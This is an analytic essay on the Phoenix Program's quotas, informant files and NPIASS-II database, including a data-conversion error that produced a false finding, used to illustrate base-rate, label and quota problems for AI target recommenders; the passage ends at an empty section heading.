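# Quotas, Informants and Databases in the Phoenix Program, and What They Imply for AI Target Recommenders

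## The Phoenix Program and machine target recommenders in outline

The Phoenix Program, called Phung Hoang in Vietnamese after a mythical bird, was a South Vietnamese campaign that ran from 1968 to 1972, backed by American advisers and money. It aimed to identify the civilian leaders and organizers of the communist movement in South Vietnam and remove them through arrest, defection or killing. Officials judged its progress by counting people, using lists, dossiers and eventually a computer database. Some armed forces now use software that proposes people or buildings as targets, and Phoenix is an unusually well-documented case of what can go wrong when an organization produces target lists on a large scale.

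### The people on the lists

Saigon and Washington called Phoenix's target the Viet Cong infrastructure, or VCI. The term covered the leaders and full-time organizers of the communist political apparatus, from the hamlet up to the party's southern headquarters. It excluded ordinary soldiers, as well as villagers whom the communists had forced to help them or hold local posts. This definition comes from the CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a briefing book that the agency's Vietnam staff prepared for William Colby's Senate confirmation hearings. Colby had overseen the American side of Phoenix from November 1968, so the book, though detailed, was written to help him defend the program.

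According to the CIA, the VCI hid supplies for troops crossing the border, found them guides, gathered intelligence, drafted recruits and collected taxes. It also governed the areas the communists controlled. The argument for attacking it separately from the army it served was that a district cleared of enemy battalions would still be unsafe if someone living in a village could kill its elected chief. The CIA blamed the VCI for more than 6,000 deaths in terrorist incidents in 1969, including those of about 90 village and 240 hamlet chiefs and officials.

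There was also a political reason. Peace talks had opened in Paris, and the communists were setting up village and hamlet governments, called "Liberation Committees", through which they could claim the countryside in a settlement. The CIA's *Assessment of the PHOENIX Program* (1968) put the number reported by early December of that year at 1,835.

The size of the VCI was never certain. American intelligence estimated about 82,000 members at the end of 1968. In 1973 estimates ranged from 50,000 to 70,000, and the CIA attributed its own higher figure to a broader definition that included committed couriers and suppliers who worked for the party part-time. The size of the target group thus depended partly on how analysts defined membership.

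### From ICEX to Phung Hoang

By 1967 many South Vietnamese services were already hunting the VCI: the National Police and its Special Branch, military security, local militias, the office that received defectors, and the Provincial Reconnaissance Units, small paramilitary teams the United States paid for. They seldom shared what they knew with each other. The Americans were not much better organized, with parallel civilian and military staffs in nearly every province.

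In July 1967 the US military command created Intelligence Coordination and Exploitation, or ICEX, to pool the information. Its planners wanted "rifle-shot" operations, which would use specific intelligence to target specific people. South Vietnam's prime minister issued a matching instruction that December. The historian Edward Miller recounts in *Behind the Phoenix Program* (2018) that American officials then chose "Phoenix" as the nearest Western equivalent of the bird in the program's Vietnamese name. A presidential decree gave the program full legal backing in July 1968, but it took about two months to reach the provinces and districts that had to carry it out.

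Colby later told Congress that Phoenix was entirely a South Vietnamese program. Most of its personnel were Vietnamese, as Miller points out, but the CIA's *Action Program*, the year-end report on ICEX for 1967, described the major effort up to then as "US-sponsored and US-generated". In mid-January 1968, the prime minister's instruction had still not reached every district. Because the Americans started the program and the Vietnamese mostly staffed it, each could later hold the other responsible.

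The program worked through district offices, where representatives of the various services worked together, kept files on suspects and planned operations. By early December 1968 there were 217 of these offices, and 173 had American advisers. The number of US military advisers to the program peaked at 704 in 1970, according to a Pentagon briefing in the CIA's *Briefings and Documents Related to PHOENIX Program* (1975).

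These offices mostly relied on police, militia and regular army units to make the arrests and fight the battles, while Phoenix staff collected the results. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969), an internal defense of the program, states that one of the program's main purposes was to "establish and maintain a ledger balance" of the VCI, whichever agency had caused the change. A death in the Phoenix figures is therefore one that Phoenix recorded, but not necessarily one that a Phoenix operation caused.

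### Three categories and three ways to be neutralized

South Vietnam's central Phung Hoang committee sorted everyone in the communist movement into three classes. Category A covered the leading officials, all of them members of the People's Revolutionary Party, the southern branch of the communist party. Category B covered the cadres, who held important but not leading positions in party committees and front organizations. Category C covered the followers, who officially were not VCI. They included rank-and-file guerrillas, soldiers, ordinary members of front groups, people who paid taxes to the Viet Cong or ran errands for them, and the general population of communist-held areas.

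On paper, the line between categories B and C decided whether a person counted, but it was hard to draw in the field. The 1968 assessment listed among the program's two most serious problems that most field personnel below province level did not know who or what made up the VCI. American staff in the program were then rejecting 30 to 40 percent of the names that the field submitted as neutralized VCI, because the submissions lacked detail about what the person had done. In October 1968 they rejected 766 names. Of these, 202 were guerrillas, 50 were soldiers and 514 had performed some service for the VCI, though 228 of the 514 might have been members. The screening therefore removed many people who belonged in category C from the count, and it may have removed true members too. By the time a reviewer struck a name, the person was already dead, in custody or on the government's side.

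The program counted "neutralizations". A neutralization was one VCI member killed, captured or induced to defect (then called "rallying"). Officials had first used the word "elimination", which the CIA called a mistake in a statement it drafted for Colby in 1973. The stated policy was to prefer defection and capture to killing, because a living prisoner could give information. But each of the three added one to the total that officials compared with the program's quotas.

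### The official totals

The yearly figures in the 1973 briefing book are the ones most often quoted. The last column is simple division.

| Year | Defected | Captured | Killed | Total | Killed, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 2,229 | 11,288 | 2,259 | 15,776 | 14% |
| 1969 | 4,832 | 8,515 | 6,187 | 19,534 | 32% |
| 1970 | 7,745 | 6,405 | 8,191 | 22,341 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,621 | 5,012 | 7,057 | 17,690 | 40% |
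| 1972 | 1,586 | 2,138 | 2,675 | 6,399 | 42% |
| All years | 22,013 | 33,358 | 26,369 | 81,740 | 32% |

The sums are right, but the rows do not all cover a full year. The 1975 Pentagon briefing gives the same numbers for 1972 and marks them as running only to the end of July, so the total of 81,740 leaves out the program's last five months.

The definition of a capture also changed. In the early years an arrest was enough, but from 1970 officials counted a capture only if the prisoner was sentenced or administratively detained for at least a year. According to the CIA, most captured suspects never went to court, and those whom provincial committees detained received nine to twelve months on average. If that average held after 1970, the new rule must have excluded many arrests from the count, and it explains some of the fall in captures.

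The change in the rule on captures does not explain the rise in killing. By 1969, before the rule changed, deaths had nearly tripled and their share of neutralizations had more than doubled from about 15 percent in 1968. The briefing book uses 1968 to show how few neutralizations were deaths, but that year has the lowest share in the table. Stricter standards for identifying VCI came into force in February 1969. They may have reduced arrests, but they can hardly have increased deaths.

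The totals look even odder when compared with the estimates of the VCI's strength. From 1969 through 1971 the program recorded 59,565 neutralizations, yet the official estimates fell only from about 82,000 to 65,000, and part of that fall came from the US military command's use of a narrower definition. The movement may have replaced more than 40,000 people. It did recruit, and the 1968 assessment judged most of those lost to be village and hamlet functionaries whom the movement could easily replace. Many of the people counted may also never have belonged to it, or the estimates may have been poor to begin with. The table gives no basis for choosing among these explanations.

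Critics called Phoenix an assassination program, while Colby and its other defenders described it as coordinated policing and intelligence work and said most of those killed died in combat.

The reporter Felix Belair wrote in *U.S. Aide Defends Pacification Program in Vietnam Despite Killings of Civilians* (1971) that Colby admitted to a House subcommittee that there had been "occasional" political assassinations, but said the program's benefits outweighed them. Later researchers have tended toward a middle position. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) credits the program with real contributions in South Vietnam but finds that it did substantial political damage to the United States. More critical historians, as summarized in the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Phoenix Program*, object that it caught mostly low-level functionaries and turned villagers against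 Saigon. The killed column cannot be used to settle this disagreement because it records deaths but not how they happened. It also doesn't show how many of the people in all three columns were VCI in the first place, a question both sides often overlook.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A target recommender is software that scores or flags people, buildings or objects and proposes them to humans as targets. Its inputs might be call records, images or reports of who has met whom. A model, which is a program that has learned its rules from past examples, gives each case a higher score the more closely it resembles examples of what the model is meant to find. Someone sets a threshold, and every case that scores above it goes on a list. A person then decides whether to act on each one.

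Each past example needs a recorded answer, member or non-member, called a label. Engineers use some labels to build the model and others to test it. A label is whatever somebody wrote down, so it may be wrong.

In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 are members of the underground. The software lists 30 people and is right about 15 of them.

| | Listed | Not listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
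| Members | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Non-members | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that belongs to the targeted group, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Precision is the share of people on the list who belong to that group, here 15 out of 30, or 50 percent. The other 15 people on the list are false positives, and the software missed five of the group's 20 members.

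The same result looks much better by other measures. The software wrongly listed only 15 of the 980 non-members, about 1.5 percent. It classified 980 of the 1,000 people correctly, which is 98 percent accuracy. But a program that listed nobody would also be 98 percent accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 20 members. When the group sought is rare, accuracy is almost useless for judging the list, and the people on the list are the ones who face arrest or attack.

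Precision depends on the district as well as on the software. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of members that the software lists and *f* for the share of non-members that it lists. Then

precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In the example, *b* is 0.02, *t* is 0.75 and *f* is about 0.015, which gives a precision of 50 percent. If the same software is used in a district with 10 members per 1,000 people, and *t* and *f* stay the same, it will list an average of seven or eight members and about 15 other people for every 1,000, so precision drops to 33 percent. A campaign that succeeds in reducing its enemy's numbers also lowers the precision of its own lists, unless its methods improve as fast as the enemy shrinks.

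All of this assumes a column showing who the true members are, which nobody in a war has. An analyst sees only the 30 names and what follows from acting on them. In Phoenix, even what followed was often unknown. The CIA reported in December 1968 that the final fate of most captured VCI was unknown. The South Vietnamese government tried to trace 127 captives of district rank or higher, all taken that August and September. By early December it had found five, apparently by accident.

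The Phoenix lists and machine-generated target lists share three failures. The first and most familiar is pressure from counts. Superiors who reward an office for the number of names it closes give it a reason to accept weaker cases, and an office using a machine can accept them simply by lowering the score threshold. The second is labels that nobody can check. If officials record a dead man as a cadre and no one can establish whether he was, the record can train a model or inflate its test results as readily as a true one. The third is feedback loops, in which a system's past outputs shape the data behind its next ones. Phoenix had such a loop by design, since it valued prisoners and defectors for the further names they could supply, and even a man arrested by mistake could supply names.

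## How a name reached the Phoenix lists and the computer file

A name usually entered Phoenix through one of the District Intelligence and Operations Coordinating Centers, or DIOCCs. In a fact sheet for the Senate, *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program In Vietnam* (1969), the US Army wrote that the Vietnamese district chief was in charge of each center, though he normally left the daily work to his deputy or the local police chief. An American intelligence officer advised them, mainly on how to organize an index of names, dossiers on individuals and files on areas. The CIA repeated this passage almost word for word in its 1973 briefing book, so the two documents count as one account of how the centers were meant to work.

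### The official route from report to sentence

Wayne Cooper, a former Phoenix adviser in the Mekong Delta, described in his newspaper article *Operation Phoenix* how the agencies were supposed to combine what they knew. The military intelligence officer would bring reports on recruiters and saboteurs. The police would have their agents report on tax collection and extortion, and the office for defectors would pass on what recent arrivals had said. Once the representatives agreed that they had found a VCI member, they would open a dossier on him and add to it by telling their informants to report on him specifically.

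An arrest order required at least three reports from different agencies and the signature of a Vietnamese official, usually the province chief. The CIA briefing book gives the timetable after an arrest. If another agency made the arrest, it had 24 hours to hand the prisoner to the National Police. The police had two days to identify the prisoner and make a first inquiry, three more to move the prisoner to an interrogation center, and up to 30 to investigate further. The province chief then had three days to check the dossier before it went to the province security committee, where he sat with the province judge, the head of the provincial council and other officials. Within seven days the committee had to sentence the prisoner, release him or send him to a military court. If every stage took the maximum time, the prisoner waited 46 days for a decision. The committee could detain someone for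 up to two years and could renew the term.

These safeguards had a large gap. When someone made an arrest without a warrant, an official could issue one afterwards. A warrant in a dossier therefore did not prove that the evidence had come before the arrest.

### What an adviser found in the files

Cooper contrasted this ideal with how Phoenix actually worked. By his account, a typical district center was cluttered with paper, with good and worthless reports mixed together. The Americans insisted on alphabetical files, but the staff did not cross-reference them by alias, family or location. This was a serious gap in a campaign against an underground movement, because if the police knew a tax collector by one name and a defector knew him by another, the center could keep two thin folders on the same man and never connect them.

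Cooper wrote that the dossiers might hold enough to launch an operation but not enough for a prosecution. The staff either kept no most-wanted lists and photographs or kept them too badly to be useful. Informants had instructions to report everything about everything. The agencies tended to send the centers whichever employees they could most easily spare. For months, the word for the target caused confusion because the Vietnamese expression the Americans used for "leading cadre" meant something closer to "low-level bureaucrat".

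Without good files, the centers could seldom send a patrol to a particular house. Cooper guessed that perhaps 5 percent of the daily operations that quotas required went to a specific place to capture a specific person. Most were sweeps, in which soldiers surrounded an area, detained every adult they found and kept them sitting for hours while someone compared their identity cards with a blacklist that "was never up to date". Sweeps caught VCI by accident, if at all, and the authorities usually let any they caught go for lack of evidence. Cooper also relayed that John Paul Vann, an American official, guessed that 90 percent of genuine VCI suspects were free within 90 days of capture.

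These are one disillusioned adviser's impressions, and he can't have seen most of the country's district centers. But the CIA, a sponsor of the program, had noticed much the same. Its December 1968 assessment found that operations against specific individuals were "not yet too common" and that sweeps and ambushes accounted for most captures. It assumed that the blacklists left out many key figures and included some innocent people. Some of the district staff responsible for this work could barely read and write, and information held at province level often never reached them. Forces running a large cordon therefore brought in defectors, when they could, to identify people on the spot.

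Complaints continued after the first year. Cooper named Robert Komer, the ambassador in charge of pacification, among the officials who had hailed the program. But by December 1970, Komer had written a report on Vietnam with a section entitled "Phung Hoang Fiasco", according to the CIA's *Renewed CIA Participation in the Phung Hoang Program* (1970).

### From worksheet to magnetic tape

The computer system grew out of these local files. Most of what researchers know about its structure comes from the political scientist Rex Douglass. His *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (2015) traces the system to a project the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began in January 1969 to let officials compare information from centers across the country.

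Staff at the district and province centers converted dossiers and reports of neutralizations into standard codes on worksheets. The worksheets went to the program's national directorate and then to a data center at the National Police Command, where operators punched the entries onto cards and an IBM 360 mainframe recorded them on magnetic tape. The surviving version, NPIASS-II, covers July 1970 to December 1972. It lists 73,712 suspects, one per row, with 45 attributes, including age, sex, job in the movement, place, and the force that made the capture or killing.

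The national file held whatever the centers had sent up, but it was never the program's only list. Village, district and province chiefs often kept their own records and their own informants. At least one American brigade set up a separate card file after finding the centers in its area weak.

Nearly half of the table's cells are empty, and no row is complete. Some gaps are easy to explain, since a suspect still at large has no prison sentence and a man who died in the field could not give his age. The codebooks don't explain some of the others. Douglass marked each cell as full or empty and used an algorithm to group rows and columns with similar gaps. The rows fell into two main groups. Douglass also found archived instructions for an earlier version of the system, which confirmed that staff had used two different worksheets.

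| Kind of record | When staff made it | Records | Share of file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralization record | After the suspect's death, capture or defection | 48,074 | 65% |
| Biographical record | While the suspect was at large | 25,638 | 35% |

To Van Xiem's entry is a neutralization record. Douglass identified him by comparing the file with declassified interrogation reports. Xiem came from North Vietnam, joined the communist-led Viet Minh in 1950 and became a full party member the next year. In February 1966 he crossed into the South with 56 other political cadres and spent the following years in the party's farmers' association in the Mekong Delta. He gave himself up on March 21, 1971, citing hardship, short rations and the government's near-total control of the province.

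He had been in the South for five years and was on no blacklist. The government learned who he was from his own confession, and four days later staff entered him in the national database under a new serial number. Interrogators in Saigon questioned him that July, after the entry was made, and produced a 30-page report with details of 52 other people. That long independent account supports his label, so his case is a useful illustration. It isn't representative, though, because no interrogator could write such a report about someone who had died in the field.

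### The list as a guide to action

Douglass thinks the neutralization records show the program as it actually happened, and he describes the biographical records as "a kind of growing wish list". Analysts had selected the names in the biographical records from a much larger pool in dossiers, blacklists and intelligence charts of the communist organization. Officials later updated only 6.6 percent of the biographical records, about 1,700, to show a neutralization, and Douglass suspects that some of these updates are coding errors. Only about 3 percent of the 49,756 people listed in the file as neutralized had been in it beforehand.

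The national file was therefore close to useless as a list of people to find. Poor bookkeeping may explain part of the low figure. To update a biographical record, a clerk had to recognize that the man on a new worksheet was a suspect already on the tape. If an alias prevented the match, the file would list the same man twice, once as at large and once as dead or in custody. Douglass gives no estimate of how often this happened.

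The worksheets also had a space for blacklists, and the entries there complicate the picture.

| Blacklist on record | People | At large | Killed | Captured | Defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most wanted | 24,285 | 65% | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| Target | 15,687 | 40% | 18% | 30% | 12% |
| Most active | 8,136 | 23% | 15% | 51% | 11% |
| None | 25,588 | 0% | 24% | 43% | 33% |

A suspect on no blacklist could enter the file only by being neutralized, so nobody in the bottom row is at large. The 25,588 people in that row make up 51 percent of everyone neutralized. The other 49 percent were already on a blacklist, and among the killed and captured alone that share is slightly more than half. Most of the blacklisted people who were neutralized, about 22,500, had no earlier biographical record in the national file, so their names must have been on lists that staff had never copied into it.

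So the blacklists had more to do with who died or went to prison than the 6.6 percent figure suggests, but it is hard to tell how much more. Staff filled in the blacklist entry after the event, whether or not the list had led anyone to the person. In a sweep like those Cooper described, soldiers detained everyone before checking the list, so a match would put a blacklisted person in the file even though no one had gone looking for him.

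The file records separately whether an operation had a specific target, and by Douglass's count about a third of killings and captures came from operations that did. Cooper's estimate of 5 percent is much lower, but it is a share of all operations rather than of killings and captures. Both figures could be right if a raid on a specific target was eight or nine times as likely as a sweep to result in a killing or capture. Local staff may also have been too quick to record a target as specific.

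The program's results look worst in the most-wanted row. Almost two-thirds of the people officials most wanted were still at large when the file closed, and more than half of those they reached were dead. People lower on the lists more often ended up in custody.

Douglass concludes from the fates recorded in the computer file that Phoenix was not predominantly an assassination program, since captures make up 45 percent of neutralizations and killings 31 percent. Killings make up a larger share of the official totals, and the one-year rule on captures probably explains much of the difference. Under that rule, officials counted 13,555 captures from January 1970 to July 1972. The file contains 22,215 captures from a period of about the same length that began and ended a few months later, so it evidently includes many captives who never served long enough to count in the official totals.

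### The "confirmed" suspects

The best-known statistical finding from NPIASS-II turned out to be an error. The political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the database to study whether staying out of a rebellion keeps civilians safe. Since the start of 1971, Phoenix staff had marked suspects in it as "confirmed" if three independent sources, or one irrefutable source, had identified them as VCI. If the program chose its targets accurately, confirmed suspects should have fared worse than the rest.

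*How Free Is Free Riding in Civil Wars* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) found that the odds of death or capture were 26 times as high for unconfirmed suspects as for confirmed ones. Of 8,079 confirmed suspects, 94 percent were still at large when the file closed and fewer than 5 percent were dead. Of 50,889 unconfirmed suspects, only 32 percent were at large, 20 percent were dead and another 32 percent were prisoners. Kalyvas and Kocher inferred that real members had an organization to hide and warn them, while innocent people stayed at home and were easy to find.

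They then estimated how many of the victims had been innocent. They assumed that the program killed or captured a fixed share *v* of the real members on its list and a fixed share *i* of the innocents, whether or not analysts had confirmed them. This gave two equations:

*v* × confirmed members + *i* × confirmed innocents = 475

*v* × unconfirmed members + *i* × unconfirmed innocents = 26,733

The numbers on the right are the people killed or captured in each category. The paper also assumes that the ratio of innocents to members was 26 times as high among the unconfirmed as among the confirmed, the same factor found for death or capture. These conditions and the known size of each category still allow a range of answers, but in all of them the program killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real member. For killings alone, the lowest estimate was just under five innocent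 people per member.

Kalyvas and Kocher also brought the result to a wider audience in an opinion piece, *Fog of War* (2016), which used it to argue that American forces in Vietnam had "systematically victimized those likely to be innocent" and that the same thing was happening in Iraq. The posted copy dates from 2016, after Douglass's correction, but the text treats the Abu Ghraib prison scandal as recent news, so they probably wrote it much earlier.

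Douglass traced the finding to the way the computer had stored the answer. "Confirmed" was a field in the dossier information of biographical records, and the IBM system stored it as a single bit. A 1 meant yes, but a 0 could mean either that the suspect was unconfirmed or that nobody had answered the question. Whoever later converted the tapes to a modern format turned every 0 into "No", so all 48,074 neutralization records, which had no answer to the question, appeared to describe unconfirmed suspects.

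Those people were all dead, captured or defectors by definition, so the "unconfirmed" category filled up with victims. Combining the published totals from the two studies shows roughly what happens when those victims are left out.

| Group | Neutralized | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records from 1971: confirmed | 492 | 8,079 | 6% |
| All records from 1971: "unconfirmed" | 34,534 | 50,889 | 68% |
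| Biographical records only: confirmed | 492 | 8,079 | 6% |
| Biographical records only: "unconfirmed" | about 1,190 | about 17,560 | 7% |

The calculation reduces the gap from 62 percentage points to about one, although the periods do not match exactly and the calculation assumes that every confirmed suspect had a biographical record.

Kalyvas and Kocher had considered that their result might come from the records. They worried that confirmation took time, so that only suspects who survived long enough could become confirmed. If so, the two groups' rates of death and capture should have converged over time, but the rates did not. This check could not detect the actual fault, because new neutralization records arrived every month and the conversion marked each of them "No".

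One of their footnotes contained a better clue. The file had a current address for nearly 64 percent of confirmed suspects but for fewer than 1 percent of unconfirmed ones, and arrest warrants showed a similar split. It seems more likely that a whole block of dossier questions was blank for nearly all the unconfirmed suspects than that the program had put more effort into the confirmed cases, as the authors concluded. The blanks may even extend to biographical records, since more than 16,000 unconfirmed suspects were at large and so had such records, yet fewer than about 500 had a current address. Some of the "No" entries in the last row of the table may therefore be missing answers as well.

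No Phoenix official ever judged those 48,074 people to be unconfirmed. That label came from the database decades later, and two careful researchers based an estimate of mass error on it. A model trained on the converted file would have learned the same false pattern. The correction removes the basis for the figure of 38 innocent people for every member, but it does not show that Phoenix mostly caught the right people. Douglass concludes that confirmation may have affected who was caught, but that the file does not record it in a way that would let anyone tell.

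### Evidence that the records were not simply invented

Douglass tested indirectly whether the whole file is fiction, as its many gaps and one serious conversion error might suggest. He took 11 attributes, including sex, age, party membership, blacklist and fate, and applied multiple correspondence analysis, a statistical method that places suspects with similar entries close together on a map. He left the suspects' jobs out of the calculation, then looked at where each job fell on the map.

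The jobs recorded for suspects were plausible. Staff had assigned every suspect one of 485 posts from an official handbook, and suspects from sections with similar work tended to fall near each other in the analysis. People in guerrilla units and military affairs sections had a high risk of death. Couriers and supply workers were more often women who were outside the party and on no wanted list, and they were usually captured. Nearly all members of the front's central committee were listed as most wanted and were still at large. The records of the government's forces were also plausible. Urban police mostly made arrests, while the local militias, which operated in more contested areas, killed more often. Douglass remarks that if officials had faked the entries or made mistakes, they had done it "in a consistent and creative way".

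This is good evidence against random invention, but weaker evidence that the suspects held the jobs recorded for them. An officer filling in a worksheet after a firefight might well record a dead man as a guerrilla, or a woman caught carrying rice as a supply worker, and such guesses would produce the same groups. According to Cooper, the authorities sometimes explained the arrest of a troublesome nationalist to American advisers by giving him a VCI title. The pattern among the government forces is harder to attribute to guesswork, since units knew what kind of force they belonged to. It supports the entries on who made an arrest or a killing, but doesn't show whether the person arrested or killed was VCI.

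## What monthly quotas did to the Phoenix count

The staff who filled in Phoenix's worksheets also had quotas to meet. The program's goal for 1968 was 12,000 neutralizations, or 1,000 a month. On October 20 it began a special campaign, due to end on February 15, 1969, that gave every province its own quota and raised the national goal to 3,000 a month. The CIA called that figure "deliberately high". Tentative plans extended it through 1969, but the goal in force that year was 1,800 a month. Even the lower goal meant removing about a quarter of the estimated VCI in a year.

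### Who set the goals and what counted

In its 1973 briefing book, the CIA attributed the quotas to the Vietnamese, who supposedly knew their own people and wanted "a real push against the infrastructure". Cooper called them a "U.S.-imposed quota system". Both had reasons for their versions, since the CIA was preparing Colby for hostile senators and Cooper was explaining why a program he had served in had failed. The CIA's earlier papers suggest that the Americans at least helped set the numbers. Its officers knew the draft goals for 1969 by mid-December 1968, and ten months later they defended the final figure as a fair projection of what the program could do.

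According to the briefing book, planners based each area's goal on the estimated strength of the VCI there, the local security situation and the capabilities of government forces. An office could count any neutralization toward its goal, but it could count captives only after they were sentenced. Planners set separate goals for senior VCI so that an office could not fill its whole quota with hamlet functionaries. These goals also gave an office a reason to record a prisoner or a dead man at a higher rank than the evidence supported.

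In March 1970, eight of South Vietnam's 44 provinces held just over half of the estimated VCI, according to figures the CIA reprinted that December. Because goals were based partly on capability, a secure province elsewhere could have been given a higher goal for having plenty of police, even if it had few VCI members left to find. Officials there would then have had to look for names in a population with a low base rate of members, which lowers precision. A researcher would need both the provincial quotas and the provincial estimates to find out how often this happened.

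The CIA gave its fullest defense of the goals in an October 1969 memo answering a critical paper on Phoenix. It argued that the goals were no more arbitrary than those of other programs in Vietnam, and that they combined known capabilities with a margin meant to encourage effort. If schools set their goals by what children could already do, it added, teenagers might still be using finger paints. An attachment to the memo conceded that the goals were "highly, but not totally arbitrary" and explained that their main purpose was to make reports from different places comparable. A manager in Saigon needed a series of numbers because he could not see for himself how the program was going, as a district chief could.

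The CIA's main evidence that the goals were realistic was that results came close to them. That argument works only if the results were independent of the goals. Offices that padded their reports to reach the required number would also have produced totals close to the goals.

### The count for 1969

According to the memo, the program neutralized 12,156 VCI from January to August 1969, slightly over 84 percent of the 14,400 required, though the memo's monthly table gives a different total.

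| 1969 | Killed | Captured | Defected | Total | Share of 1,800 goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 542 | 1,483 | 368 | 2,393 | 133% |
| February | 376 | 624 | 230 | 1,230 | 68% |
| March | not given | not given | not given | 1,481 | 82% |
| April | 557 | 871 | 367 | 1,795 | 100% |
| May | 462 | 674 | 326 | 1,462 | 81% |
| June | 475 | 565 | 303 | 1,343 | 75% |
| July | 666 | 703 | 421 | 1,790 | 99% |
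| August | 598 | 783 | 458 | 1,839 | 102% |
| Eight months | | | | 13,333 | 93% |

The table adds up to 1,177 more neutralizations than the text reports. A misprinted row is unlikely to be the cause, because the categories add up correctly in every month that has them, and another table, which sorts the same people by rank, gives identical totals from February to August. The gap doesn't match any single month's total either, and the memo does not explain it. The error made the program look worse, so it is very unlikely to have been a deliberate exaggeration, but the agency was using these numbers to defend Phoenix and apparently did not notice that the two totals differed by almost a tenth.

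The CIA also predicted that the program would reach 95 to 105 percent of the year's goal. The final total was 19,534, or 90 percent of the required 21,600. If the monthly table is right, the program averaged about 1,550 neutralizations a month from September to December, well below the August figure.

This shortfall is evidence against the idea that offices simply invented whatever number their superiors wanted. Three of the eight months in the table came within 40 of the 1,800 goal, which looks suspicious, but the other five missed it by more than 300. National totals are also a poor way to detect padding, because they combine the returns of more than 200 districts, each with its own reasons to go over or under.

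The memo's claim about quality is weaker than its claim about quantity. To show that Phoenix was reaching more important people, the CIA reported that officials at district level or higher rose from 17 percent of neutralizations in February to 23 percent in August. The table by rank gives 15 percent for February, and 17 percent is April's figure. More importantly, the share was already 22 percent in January, so it barely rose over the eight months. The apparent rise came from starting the comparison in February, the worst month.

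### Why the total halved in February

In February 1969, Phoenix staff began applying stricter criteria, approved by both governments, for identifying someone as VCI. The total number of captures, defections and killings fell by 49 percent from January. Captures fell by 58 percent, defections by 38 percent and killings by 31 percent, with captures accounting for almost three-quarters of the total drop.

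The new criteria applied to the reports themselves, so they could have reduced the count immediately without any change in what soldiers and police were doing. But other events at about the same time could also have affected the count, so the timing alone does not show that about half the people in the January count did not belong there. The special campaign ended on February 15. The Accelerated Pacification Campaign, a three-month drive to bring contested hamlets under government control, had finished at the end of January. The lunar new year holiday, Tet, fell in mid-February, and communist forces began an offensive later in the month.

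A longer series helps to sort these out. The figures below are rounded monthly averages from the CIA's table. The last row leaves out March because the CIA gave no breakdown for it.

| Period | Killed | Captured | Defected | Total | Killed, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 1968 | 126 | 815 | 126 | 1,067 | 12% |
| October 1968–January 1969 | 416 | 1,360 | 366 | 2,141 | 19% |
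| February–August 1969 | 522 | 703 | 351 | 1,577 | 33% |

The holiday and the offensive cannot be the main reason for the fall in captures, since captures would have recovered once they were over, and they did not reach even 900 in any later month for which there are figures. The end of the two campaigns is a stronger alternative explanation. During the campaigns, military commanders had orders to support operations against the VCI as fully as any other combat, and some of those operations were very large. In one that began in November 1968, nine US Marine and South Vietnamese battalions, with police and Korean troops, put a 15-mile cordon around part of Quang Nam province and screened the residents. They had captured 71 VCI by December 1. When such operations became less common, captures would have dropped under any definition, and from February they were only about 14 percent below their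 level before the campaign.

However, killings and defections stayed at around three to four times their averages for the first nine months of 1968. If the government's forces had simply relaxed, captures, killings and defections should all have fallen back together. It seems likely that the new criteria removed many captives from the count, though probably far fewer than the 859 by which captures fell in one month.

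The number of supposed district-level and higher officials fell by 64 percent in February, compared with 44 percent for village and hamlet members. This is surprising, because one would expect a stricter definition to exclude mainly minor people, such as porters and villagers who had run errands. The criteria may have exposed inflated ranks as well as doubtful memberships. Alternatively, large military operations may have been the main way to reach senior officials in their base areas. The best evidence would be the number of names that reviewers rejected that month. The CIA had reported that number for October 1968, but its 1969 memo does not give the February figure.

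In the last ten days of October 1968, at the start of the special campaign, six provinces met or exceeded their monthly quotas. The CIA found this encouraging. The provinces may have had good files and lacked only the orders to use them, or they may have labeled enough people VCI to meet the quota because Saigon was counting. Reviewers provided some protection against the second possibility by rejecting a third or more of the names, mostly for lack of detail. But an office could get more names accepted by writing fuller descriptions, whether or not it knew more about the people.

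### Why more of the people counted were dead

The share of neutralizations that were killings rose most between 1968 and 1969, from 14 percent to 32 percent, before the one-year rule on captures took effect in 1970. In the monthly figures, the share began to climb in October 1968, when the special campaign started, and jumped again in February 1969, when captures fell sharply.

Captives disappeared from the count, and the number of people recorded as killed also rose, from 126 a month before the campaign to 522 a month after it. One likely reason is the army's growing part in the program. Military units acting on their own accounted for 159 neutralizations in October 1968, more than ever before. Soldiers who attack a defended base kill a larger share of the people they find than police who search a house.

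The CIA mentioned another reason that December. Suspects kept slipping out of custody, and the forces hunting them had become "somewhat shy of taking risks" to capture them alive, especially for the second time. They complained about this directly to the interior minister. Weak prisons and courts may therefore have led to more deaths even without the quotas. A third possibility is that units recorded more of the people they had killed in ordinary fighting as VCI because those deaths now counted toward the quotas. We cannot tell from the figures which of these explanations are right.

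Officials in Washington did not draw attention to the change. The Army's fact sheet for senators from the last months of 1969, *Phung Hoang/Phoenix Program In Vietnam*, describes the percentage killed as "quite low" and cites the 1968 figure of 15 percent. By then the CIA had monthly figures showing about twice that share for 1969.

The 1970 rule accounts for much of the later rise to 42 percent. Replacing only the 1969 capture figure with the lower 1970 figure raises the killed share for 1969 from 32 percent to about 35.5 percent, close to the 37 percent recorded in 1970. The NPIASS-II database also supports this. It includes many of the captives the rule left out, and its killed share of 31 percent is almost exactly the official share for 1969. So the killed share probably did rise sharply between 1968 and 1969, while most of the increase after that came from leaving captives out.

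The rule was a sensible attempt to stop offices from getting credit for people they soon released. But it also made a killing more certain to count than a capture, because a captive now counted only if a provincial committee imposed a long enough sentence, while a killing counted as soon as reviewers accepted the name. This conflicted with the stated policy of preferring prisoners. There is little sign that the rule changed behavior on a large scale, though. Killings rose by 32 percent in 1970, but defections rose by 60 percent, and killings then fell in 1971.

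### What advisers saw

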